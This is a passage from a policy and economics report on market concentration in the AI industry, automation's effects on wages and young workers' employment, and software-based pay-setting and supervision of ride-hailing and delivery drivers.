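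Concentration therefore increases along the supply chain from models back to raw materials. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on models, the least concentrated part of the chain, and that American competition authorities cannot reach most of the rest because it is abroad.

The mineral scores count countries rather than firms, so they would stay the same no matter how many Chinese companies competed to refine gallium. But the Chinese government can restrict exports by all these companies. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

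Chipmakers spend very little on gallium, so a higher price would hardly affect them. Akimitsu expresses this with a standard result from economics: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ%. If the input is a thousandth of the cost, doubling its price adds only about 0.1%. But losing the input could stop production. China's leverage comes from its ability to withhold gallium, since it would gain little by charging more.

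The score for AI models is less reliable. It is based on one platform, OpenRouter, which software developers use to send requests to models from many companies. These developers can easily switch models, so they probably spread their business more widely than other customers do.

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, estimates in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Even if their shares were equal, the index would be at least 2,352, about twice Akimitsu's score for models.

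### From one layer to the next

A low score in one layer also doesn't rule out power that spans several. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google also invest in model developers, build their own models and sell products that use them.

In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the AI industry's power comes from control over computing power, data, skilled staff and routes to customers. Since about 2012, researchers have improved AI largely by using more data and computation, which favoured companies that already had plenty of both. Start-ups that seemed likely to challenge those companies came to depend on them. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

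Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI are the most detailed example. At first, Microsoft supplied computing power at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, OpenAI promised to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and to share its future revenue, so part of Microsoft's investment would come back as sales.

By mid-2025 OpenAI could use other cloud companies, but according to Brennan and colleagues, Microsoft still had access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a claim to 20% of its revenue, up to $92 billion. Microsoft's cloud was also the only one through which developers could buy direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had some leverage because its board could invoke a clause that would deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%.

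Cloud start-ups can become dependent in a similar way. CoreWeave, which Nvidia has invested in, promised to relieve the shortage of computing power. When it prepared to go public, its financial documents showed that it had large debts and relied almost entirely on the big technology companies it was supposed to compete with, such as Microsoft.

Large companies can also place their AI in products that people already use. Google added its Gemini model to its search engine, which a federal court had found in 2024 to be an illegal monopoly. Microsoft promotes its Copilot assistant to businesses that use its office software. When the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that AI start-ups cannot reach enough customers without the large companies' products.

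Companies also get data from their existing products. Meta can use AI to label things for sale in the photos and videos that people post on Facebook and Instagram, then use those labels for advertising. A competitor without a social network would have no comparable source of data.

Model developers can now do to other software firms what cloud companies did to them. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* warns that developers compete with firms that build on their models. Anthropic, for instance, sells the programming tool Claude Code and also supplies models for other companies' programming tools. It could restrict how those companies use its models or cut off their access.

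### Who carries the risk

Brennan and colleagues also argue that the largest companies will profit even if demand for AI disappoints. These companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2024, and four of them expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. If demand fell, they could use some of the buildings for ordinary cloud services and let leases on others run out. Electricity companies would find it harder to withdraw because they build power plants and lines to last decades, but their contracts with large customers guarantee payments for about two years on average.

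Brennan and colleagues report that electricity bills in Georgia rose by 37% in less than two years, and attribute the increase to demand from data centres. Indiana exempts data centres from its 7% sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years. A 1,000-megawatt centre there would pay about $493 million a year for power, so the exemption could cost the state $1.7 billion over the full period. This estimate assumes the company would have built in Indiana even without the tax break.

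Wheeler (2026) adds in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could increase concentration, because dominant firms might buy their failing rivals.

Brennan and colleagues argue that cloud companies will gain if computing power stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if it becomes cheap, because their costs will fall. This prediction is hard to test because it fits both outcomes, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about contracts and subsidies.

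In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's latest with far less computation. Nvidia then lost nearly 17% of its value in a day, while Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently expected cheap models to hurt the leading chip company and help companies with many customers, though share prices are only a rough indication of who would benefit.

Since publishing *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute has paid more attention to the industry's physical needs. It published a report in November 2025 on the weakening of nuclear regulation to benefit AI, followed by a data centre toolkit. It also worked with the website Tech Policy Press on a series about Europe. One article in the series, *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026), argues that when European AI companies succeed, much of the value still goes to American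 model developers and cloud companies.

### AI agents as gatekeepers

The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, extends the concern to personal AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released these agents to consumers since mid-2026. Colville (2026) sets out the institute's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*.

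The companies want one assistant to replace dozens of apps and websites. It would buy groceries, book holidays, select news and deal with government offices. If only a few companies supplied these assistants, they could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers, or use what they know about each customer to set individual prices. They could also influence which political news people see. In the most extreme case Colville describes, a company could use its control over access to essential services for political coercion.

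Colville thinks companies with many existing products have the best chance of reaching this position. He lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products, and classifies them by whether they steer users towards the company's own services and whether they share data or features with its assistant. Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Maps, for example, hold much of the information an assistant would need to plan someone's day.

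Colville thinks competition should limit abuse because dissatisfied users could switch agents. But an agent can have a conflict of interest even in a competitive market, for instance if its maker earns a commission from a shop. Sally Hubbard raised this problem in an earlier report for the Open Markets Institute. According to the institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, she wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent works for a company.

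Most of these harms are still predictions. When the Autorité de la concurrence adopted its opinion in July 2026, chatbots in France already recommended products, but agents that complete purchases were not yet available there. The authority's market figures count against part of Colville's argument and the similar argument in *Artificial Power*. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the three leading suppliers without the advantage of owning a major phone operating system or office suite. They did still need other companies' data centres.

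Access to phone features could matter more as AI agents take on more tasks. To move a meeting, an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants access to eleven Android features that Google's own services can use. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Bologa (2026) supports wider access but points out that it also lets another company handle private messages and act in the user's name.

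### Computing power and academic research

Universities have lost ground to companies as AI research has become more expensive. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), AI Now's Meredith Whittaker argues that the progress of the 2010s owed more to concentrated data and computing power than to new scientific ideas. Academics who wanted to work on the most advanced systems therefore needed a company's resources, which they could get through a grant, a joint appointment or free use of its cloud. Whittaker thinks this dependence gives companies influence over which questions researchers ask and makes it risky for researchers to criticise those companies. She compares it to the Cold War, when military funding shaped much of American science.

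This dependence developed gradually. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the AI boom in 2012, on two graphics cards made for video games. Later models needed far more computing power. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

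These figures show who can afford to build leading models. They are weaker evidence that companies decide what academics study, since much research on AI's social effects, for example, requires no large model. Brennan and colleagues add that company laboratories have a dominant presence at the main machine learning conferences, where researchers build their reputations. The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper at Google is more direct evidence of company control, but it concerned an employee, and university researchers do not usually need a company's approval to publish.

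Open-weight models give academics some independence. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that models learn in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and modify them. Researchers still depend on what a company chooses to release, which rarely includes all the training data. In 2024 David Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that calling such models "open" distracts from the concentrated computing industry behind them.

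### How far open and cheap models weaken the argument

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months in early December. According to Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July.

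Prices have also fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold each year. No laboratory has a secure lead either. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied on its combined index of capabilities.

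All this evidence counts strongly against the idea that one company will soon control AI models. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* presents research suggesting that generative AI may not repeat the pattern that produced the earlier technology giants. The same evidence weakens one of AI Now's replies to DeepSeek, in which Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that progress at the cutting edge would still require enormous amounts of computation. That holds for the first company to reach a new level of ability, but others have kept catching up within months.

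Entering the market is still expensive. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, described the rising cost of training as a growing barrier, even though the many available models made the market look very competitive. Several of the companies that publish strong open-weight models are rich or well funded, and could stop publishing them. Comparisons of public models also leave out systems that companies offer only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with its most capable model in April 2026.

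Kaltheuner and Saari consider what would happen if models became cheap and interchangeable. In one scenario, profits would move to chip companies and to the cloud companies that can run models at the lowest cost. In another, which they take from Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, the leading laboratories would sell agents and business software that customers find too expensive to remove. Both could happen at once. A hospital could choose freely among five models and still depend on one cloud company for computing and one agent for its daily work.

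Chipmaking stays highly concentrated whether models are open or closed, because both need advanced processors and free model licences do not give ASML a competitor. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, which reduces their dependence on Nvidia, but TSMC manufactures those chips as well as Nvidia's. Falling AI prices could even increase demand for chips if people respond by using AI much more.

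The evidence that cloud computing is concentrated is mixed. Akimitsu's index is below the American threshold, and open-weight models let customers move between suppliers, but most organisations cannot afford to run large models on their own machines. TechRadar's *Is Big Tech's grip on global influence already unbreakable?* reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had moved to classify Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as gatekeepers, a legal category for platforms with significant market power.

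The market for agents is concentrated today, but it is the newest of these markets, and its current leaders may not last. Whether they do depends largely on whether people can take their history and permissions with them when they switch agents.

A competitive market for models would do little to reassure Kulveit and colleagues, because competition lowers the price of the AI that could replace people's work. A monopolist might charge enough to slow that replacement. The evidence of competition that most weakens AI Now's warning about control of models therefore strengthens this part of the case for gradual disempowerment.

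## How automation affects wages and workers' bargaining power

Cheap AI can replace a worker only if it can do the worker's job. Most jobs combine many activities, and AI may do some well and others badly. Economists who study automation therefore divide work into tasks, such as reading a scan, lifting a patient or sending a bill, and ask whether a person or a machine performs each one.

### The task model

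Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, developed the best-known version of this approach in papers published from 2018 onwards. They treat production as a long list of tasks. Firms give each task to people or to machines, depending on which can do it more cheaply. In the simplest form of the model, customers spend an equal share of their money on every task. If people perform 60% of the tasks, they earn 60% of national income, so the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. The average wage follows from this:

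average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. Machines then take over a sixth of the work people did, and the labour share falls to 50%. If output per worker rises by 15%, to $115,000, the average wage falls by about 4%, to $57,500. If output per worker rises by 30%, to $130,000, the average wage rises by about 8%, to $65,000. The average wage stays at $60,000 if output per worker rises by 20%.

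Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect, and raises them by making production cheaper, which they call the productivity effect. The productivity effect is larger when machines are much cheaper than people. With a fixed amount of capital, automating a tenth of all tasks raises output per worker by 15% if machines do those tasks for about a quarter of what people cost. Keeping wages level takes a 20% rise, which requires machines that cost only about a sixth as much as people.

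Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace workers but adds little output. Self-checkout tills are a common example. If two AI systems took over the same tasks, the one that was only slightly cheaper than people would hurt wages more than the one that was much cheaper. A forecast that AI will do little for productivity, such as Acemoglu's in 2024, should therefore not reassure workers.

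New tasks for people work in the opposite direction. Suppose people do half the tasks in the economy and produce $115,000 each. Firms then start offering services that need new human skills, which brings the labour share back to 60% and raises output by another 10%, to $126,500. The average wage is now $75,900, more than a quarter above where it began, even though machines still do the automated tasks.

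If machines took over every task and no new tasks for humans appeared, the labour share would fall to zero. People could still offer to work, but no employer would pay them more than a machine would cost for the same job. Wages could also fall a long way before this point. If the labour share dropped from 50% to 10% while output per worker tripled from $130,000 to $390,000, the average wage would fall from $65,000 to $39,000. Wages could therefore rise for a period and then collapse, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model.

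This conclusion depends on the assumption of equal spending on every task. If customers badly want things only people can do, such as nursing, they may spend more on them as everything else gets cheaper. People would then earn a larger share of income than the fraction of tasks they perform. This would slow the fall in the labour share, but only while machines could not do the remaining tasks.

### Why the labour share did not vanish long ago

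In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain why nearly all income does not go to the owners of machines, even after two centuries of automation. In the United States, workers' share of national income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, then fell from 58% in 1981 to 52% in 2016. In manufacturing it fell much further, from 74% to 46% of the value the industry added.

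Kulveit and colleagues say the labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century. The two accounts differ partly because economists define the share differently, including how they divide a self-employed person's income between work and capital. But a fall of six points shows that the share can decline for decades without anyone replacing workers altogether.

Rich countries use more machines than poor ones, yet their workers tend to receive a larger share of income. In 2020 labour income was 60.5% of GDP in Northern America and 43.4% in northern Africa. This comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, because countries also differ in their reliance on oil and other natural resources. But it suggests that more machines do not always mean a smaller share for workers.

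Acemoglu and colleagues attribute most of the recovery after earlier waves of automation to new tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in an occupational specialty that did not exist in 1940. For example, "data scientist" entered the official American list of occupations only in 2018. By 2024, about 246,000 people held the job, earning a median of $113,000 a year.

New tasks often come too late to help the people who lost the old ones, or go to other people. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, as factories replaced hand looms. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work in American factories and offices appeared in roughly the same occupations as existing jobs. After 1980, automation removed mainly production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

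### *Power and Progress*

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that wages rise automatically when technology makes an economy more productive. They argue that who gains depends on the direction of innovation, meaning whether inventors and companies develop machines that give people new tasks or machines that only replace them. It also depends on countervailing power, the ability of unions, voters and other organised groups to claim part of the gain from employers and political elites.

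Demand for labour is not enough to make workers better off. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made cotton far more profitable and increased the demand for field workers in the American South. But those workers were enslaved and could claim none of the profit, and planters forced them to work harder. In medieval Europe, nobles and the Church similarly took most of the extra wealth from better ploughs and mills.

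In nineteenth-century Britain both conditions eventually improved. Railways and new manufacturing industries needed engineers, clerks and other skilled workers. Workers also organised unions and won the vote, which helped them get higher pay and safer factories. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that much of the twentieth century followed the same pattern, until companies put more effort into automation and unions lost strength.

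This history bears on the distinction that Kulveit and colleagues draw between explicit and implicit alignment. A strike is a deliberate way to steer a company, but it works only if the strikers have leverage, meaning that the company needs the labor they withhold. A strike at a fully automated factory would not stop production.

Employers may also automate to reduce this leverage. For example, suppose a firm produces $100 million of value a year, of which $60 million goes to workers and $40 million to owners. A new machine lowers the total to $95 million, perhaps because it makes more mistakes, but lets the firm cut its wage bill to $50 million. The economy loses $5 million, but the owners gain $5 million and will want the machine.

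Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere, and that this reduces workers' earnings. Managers who face a hostile union have a further reason to automate, because having fewer workers who can strike weakens the workers' bargaining power.

Some workers distinguish tools that save time from tools that replace their skill. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which sped up typing and editing. In 2023 they went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI, which could take over the storytelling that studios pay them for.

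### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what people can do. They divide technological change into five categories, only one of which is always pro-worker.

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on labour share | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes people faster at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Close to none | Unclear, because higher output may lower prices |
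| Capital-augmenting: improves a machine at its existing task | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Close to none | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automation: moves tasks from people to machines | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Existing expertise loses value |
| Creation of new tasks | Fibre-optic networks that somebody must plan and maintain | Rises | New expertise gains value |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less trained people do an expert's task | A clip-on device that measures blood oxygen | Could rise or fall | Newcomers gain, and established experts may lose |

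AI can affect the same job in several of these ways. The paper describes three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. The first uses cameras and sensors to direct every movement, so that an untrained person can do the work. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training. The second suggests tests and handles paperwork while a trained mechanic makes the decisions. This makes mechanics more capable, though beginners may start to compete with experienced colleagues. The third helps aircraft mechanics learn to repair spacecraft, a growing field with few established workers to displace.

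Ride-hailing apps illustrate how employment figures can mislead. With the apps, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, but their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. Many people gained a way to earn money, but established drivers lost the bargaining power that their scarce skill had given them.

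Some pro-worker tools already exist. A delivery platform in China added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than colleagues with similar experience, but after the change their reviews caught up and their overall performance surpassed that of other couriers. Schneider Electric built an assistant that helps engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halves the time they need to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to raise demand for engineers but have no data on its effect on wages.

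Their broader claim, that companies invest too little in such tools, also rests on limited evidence. They acknowledge that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how AI investment is split between automation and pro-worker uses. They suggest it might lean towards automation because employers gain from making workers replaceable, software companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and many AI researchers see the field's highest goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work.

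A tool's purpose can matter as much as its design. An assistant that guides cleaners through their work is meant to help them act independently, while Amazon uses similar technology in an app meant to supervise delivery drivers.

### Weak growth as a rival explanation

The economic historian Aaron Benanav doubts that machines are the main reason for weak demand for workers. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he argues that the world's factories can produce more than they can profitably sell. Companies therefore invest less, the economy grows slowly, and displaced factory workers move into insecure service jobs. People in rich countries can rarely afford to stay unemployed for long, so weak demand for workers mostly leads to underemployment, such as part-time or badly paid work.

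The argument relies on the fact that employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus growth in output per worker. Balakrishnan (2022), in *Swan Song of the Ultraleft*, a critical review of the book, quotes Benanav's manufacturing figures for the early twenty-first century. Output per worker rose by 2.7% a year and output by only 0.9%, so employment must have fallen by about 1.8% a year. If output had grown by 4% a year, employment would have risen by about 1.3% a year with the same growth in output per worker. Manufacturing's share of American workers fell from 22% in 1970 to 8% in 2017, while its productivity grew more slowly than it had after the Second World War.

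Balakrishnan objects that this relation does not explain why output grew slowly or why the slowdown should continue. Benanav also pays little attention to the supply of workers, which may shrink as populations age. When the review appeared, American unemployment was near a record low. Benanav could reply that unemployment figures miss bad jobs, but underemployment is hard to measure, so the claim that it keeps rising is hard to test.

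Slow productivity growth is Benanav's best evidence against the claim that machines were rapidly replacing workers. It is weaker evidence against the task model, in which so-so automation can displace many people while adding little to output. Both explanations can also be true, and Benanav accepts that new technology destroys more jobs in a slow-growing economy, where fewer other employers are hiring.

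### Worker-replacing progress

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz take near-complete replacement more seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), they analyse what they call worker-replacing progress, in which a machine can do the same work as a person. Adding such machines has the same effect on wages as adding workers, and competition pushes pay down towards the cost of running the machine.

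Wages might later recover if the economy also built more of the factories, equipment and infrastructure that all this labour needs. But some inputs, such as land, cannot grow in the same way. If people and machines compete for a scarce input, its owners can collect much of the gain while wages stay low. Kulveit and colleagues similarly fear that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy.

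Korinek and Stiglitz think automation need not lead to poverty, because a more productive economy could in principle compensate everyone who lost, provided the winners shared enough of their gains. Where such transfers are costly or politically difficult, they favour steering innovation towards technology that raises demand for workers. Some of their recommendations therefore overlap with Acemoglu and Johnson's, but they give more attention to a future in which people have few useful tasks left to do.

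### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI and employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could affect.

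They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and it rose by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations while rising by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

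Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before, so the fall in their employment came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them. Base pay changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude to separate occupations where AI mainly does the work from those where it mainly helps someone do it. Young people's employment fell where AI mainly does the work, while employment was flat or rising where it mainly helps, especially for older workers. This pattern fits the distinction between automation and pro-worker technology better than it fits a general slump in office work.

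The study has three acknowledged weaknesses. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for education halves the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18% to 9%. In a larger set of firms, the same control reduces the decline from 19% to 6%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. However, controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach.

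Some of the decline also came before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed relative to other work early in the pandemic, then started to fall back in 2020. Relative to other work, it has fallen about 30 percentage points since that peak, and 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

The pattern is much weaker in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the relative decline was about 13% in the ADP data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a result compatible with no decline. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

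#### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits. Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally face a much lower risk than others. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the release.

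The change closely tracked interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed for the possibility that exposed occupations are more sensitive to interest rates, they no longer found a significant separate effect for the period after ChatGPT's release. They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. This gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

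A Brookings review describes a similar result from Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that in 2022 job advertisements began to fall more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. AI models were still weak then, so AI is unlikely to have caused the initial fall.

These studies are less informative about what happened later. New graduates often cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the insurance records barely change when a firm stops hiring them. The LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost the same estimate after controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. However, they base that measure of sensitivity on earlier rate changes, and it may suit manufacturing better than office work. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked.

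*What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, suggests a way to reconcile the findings. With additional controls, an earlier version of the ADP study showed no notable decline in entry-level employment until 2024. Interest rates and a correction after heavy pandemic hiring may explain the first part of the decline, while AI may explain more of the later part. This is plausible, but according to the study's newer version, estimates that control for changes at each firm have become more sensitive to how researchers set them up.

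#### Results from other data

Unemployment figures show little sign that workers in occupations exposed to AI are faring worse than others. According to SIEPR, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and 2026, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. But among recent graduates, unemployment rose by 1.6 points in three years, reaching 5.6% in early 2026.

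Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They looked at June to August 2026, when new graduates were searching for work and AI use at work was more common than in earlier years. Unemployment among the young graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when Fairlie and Wu counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started looking.

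Their result is the most direct evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates. It does not contradict the ADP findings outright, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop after failing to become a programmer is still employed. The pattern also appears in France, where Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

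Studies of individual companies have produced conflicting results about which workers gain from AI. Equitable Growth's *Tracking new research on artificial intelligence and its impact* describes one study in which firms that invested in AI hired more junior workers and reduced senior roles, and another in which the share of junior jobs shrank as firms' exposure to AI rose.

Companies' explanations for layoffs are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. An executive who hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to blame AI for the resulting layoffs, a practice critics call AI washing. In a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years, according to Fortune.

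*White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing* (2026), by the advocacy group TechEquity, covers 28 widely cited studies of job displacement and reports many methodological caveats and significant gaps in the data. Data & Society (2026) is also wary of dramatic claims about job losses, and points out that investors have a stake in such claims because replacing office workers is one way to recover the enormous cost of AI infrastructure.

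The studies provide stronger evidence that hiring has declined for some young workers than for any particular estimate of AI's contribution. They also provide little evidence about workers' bargaining power. A company that stops hiring beginners still needs its experienced staff, whose position may even improve for a while. But if few beginners are hired, fewer people will gain experience, and employers may later have to choose between scarce experts and machines. They will then have a stronger reason to automate the experts' work too.

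### If no new human tasks appear

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the limiting case of the task model, in which labour's share of income approaches zero. Most economists in this debate treat that case as avoidable because they think people can create new human tasks, and that governments, companies and unions can influence how quickly they do so.

The disagreement is over whether people or AI would do the new tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for new cognitive work as well as old. If it does, new services would increase output without restoring the labour share, because companies could assign the work to AI from the start.

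Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool which let anyone do anything without training or judgment would "fully commodify labor", meaning that human work would no longer be scarce and would lose most of its price. But they doubt that AGI is close, and they expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work. They argue that a doctor can benefit from an imperfect instrument, whereas an automatic system must be right almost every time. This argument weakens as AI systems become more reliable, even if companies never build anything they would call AGI.

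Steering innovation also takes power. Unions can bargain over new machines as long as employers need their members, and governments have more reason to listen to workers when taxes on wages provide much of their revenue. If labour's share of income fell far enough, workers would have the least leverage over technology at the time they had the strongest reason to demand a different kind.

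## How software is used to set pay and supervise workers

Workers can also lose power while they keep their jobs. A ride-hailing company needs drivers as much as a taxi firm does, but it can know far more about each driver than most taxi firms could. The drivers, however, may not know how the company calculates their pay. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. Critics argue that it lets a company deal with each worker separately, on terms that only the company understands.

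### From data to an individual offer

Companies that use software to set pay and supervise workers start by recording what the workers do. Uber's app logs when drivers are available, where they are and which trips they accept. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that when British drivers used data protection law to request their records, Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver.

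A company can then use such records to predict the lowest pay a worker will accept. Kala (2025) compares this to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose one driver would accept £9 for a trip and another would accept no less than £12 for the same trip. A company that needs both drivers and pays a single rate must offer each £12, or £24 in total. If it can predict each driver's minimum, it pays only £21, and the first driver never learns that the other was paid more.

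Companies use software's predictions about workers to make individual pay offers, or to rate or penalize them. For example, Amazon hires small contractors to deliver parcels, and their bonuses depend on scorecards for things like safety and reliability. Some of the data comes from cameras in the vans. Some cameras wrongly marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, and the drivers lost bonuses as a result. Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that fixing such errors would not solve the main problem, because even accurate cameras would help Amazon control people it does not legally employ.

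Workers can rarely see the rule behind a decision, so they have little basis for contesting it. Uber removed passengers' fares from British drivers' earnings reports when it changed its pricing in 2023, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. One driver who complained about how the fare was split told Binns and colleagues that Uber treated his acceptance of the trip as consent to the price.

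This secrecy also affects ordinary employees. In 2020, unionised IBM staff in Japan complained that the company would not explain how it used AI to help evaluate them and decide on pay rises. Fordham Law News reports that, after an official investigation, IBM agreed in a settlement to tell the union which 40 categories of data it used.

### Dubal's fieldwork with drivers

Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising in the San Francisco Bay Area. From 2014 she attended their meetings and protests, joined their group chats and interviewed them. She also supported their campaigns by speaking at hearings and to journalists.

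Veena Dubal uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to describe companies paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data such as location, demand and behaviour. The term covers how companies assign jobs as well as how they price them, because a long wait for a trip lowers a driver's hourly earnings whatever the trip pays.

Dubal describes three main ways in which Uber influences its drivers:

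- **Base fares** affect whether a driver accepts a trip. California drivers used to receive a set amount per mile and minute, but in 2022 Uber replaced this with an upfront offer whose calculation it does not disclose.
- **Surges** raise pay in busy areas to attract drivers there. Drivers told Dubal that people in the same area see different surge rates.
- **Quests** are bonuses for completing a certain number of trips, for example $50 to $200 for a hundred trips in a week. Uber does not offer them to everyone, and the amounts vary.

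A driver called Domingo had completed 95 of the 96 trips he needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes in a popular area for the last one. He suspected that Uber was sending trips to drivers who were further from a bonus. Dubal recorded similar suspicions 28 times between 2020 and 2022. These accounts show that drivers distrust the system, but Domingo could not tell from his wait whether Uber was deliberately delaying him or demand was low.

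Drivers may not know what they earn. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group in California, worked with researchers on a study of 55 drivers in late 2021. The study put average pay at $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. When the group met 65 drivers to discuss the result, none believed it until they had worked through the numbers.

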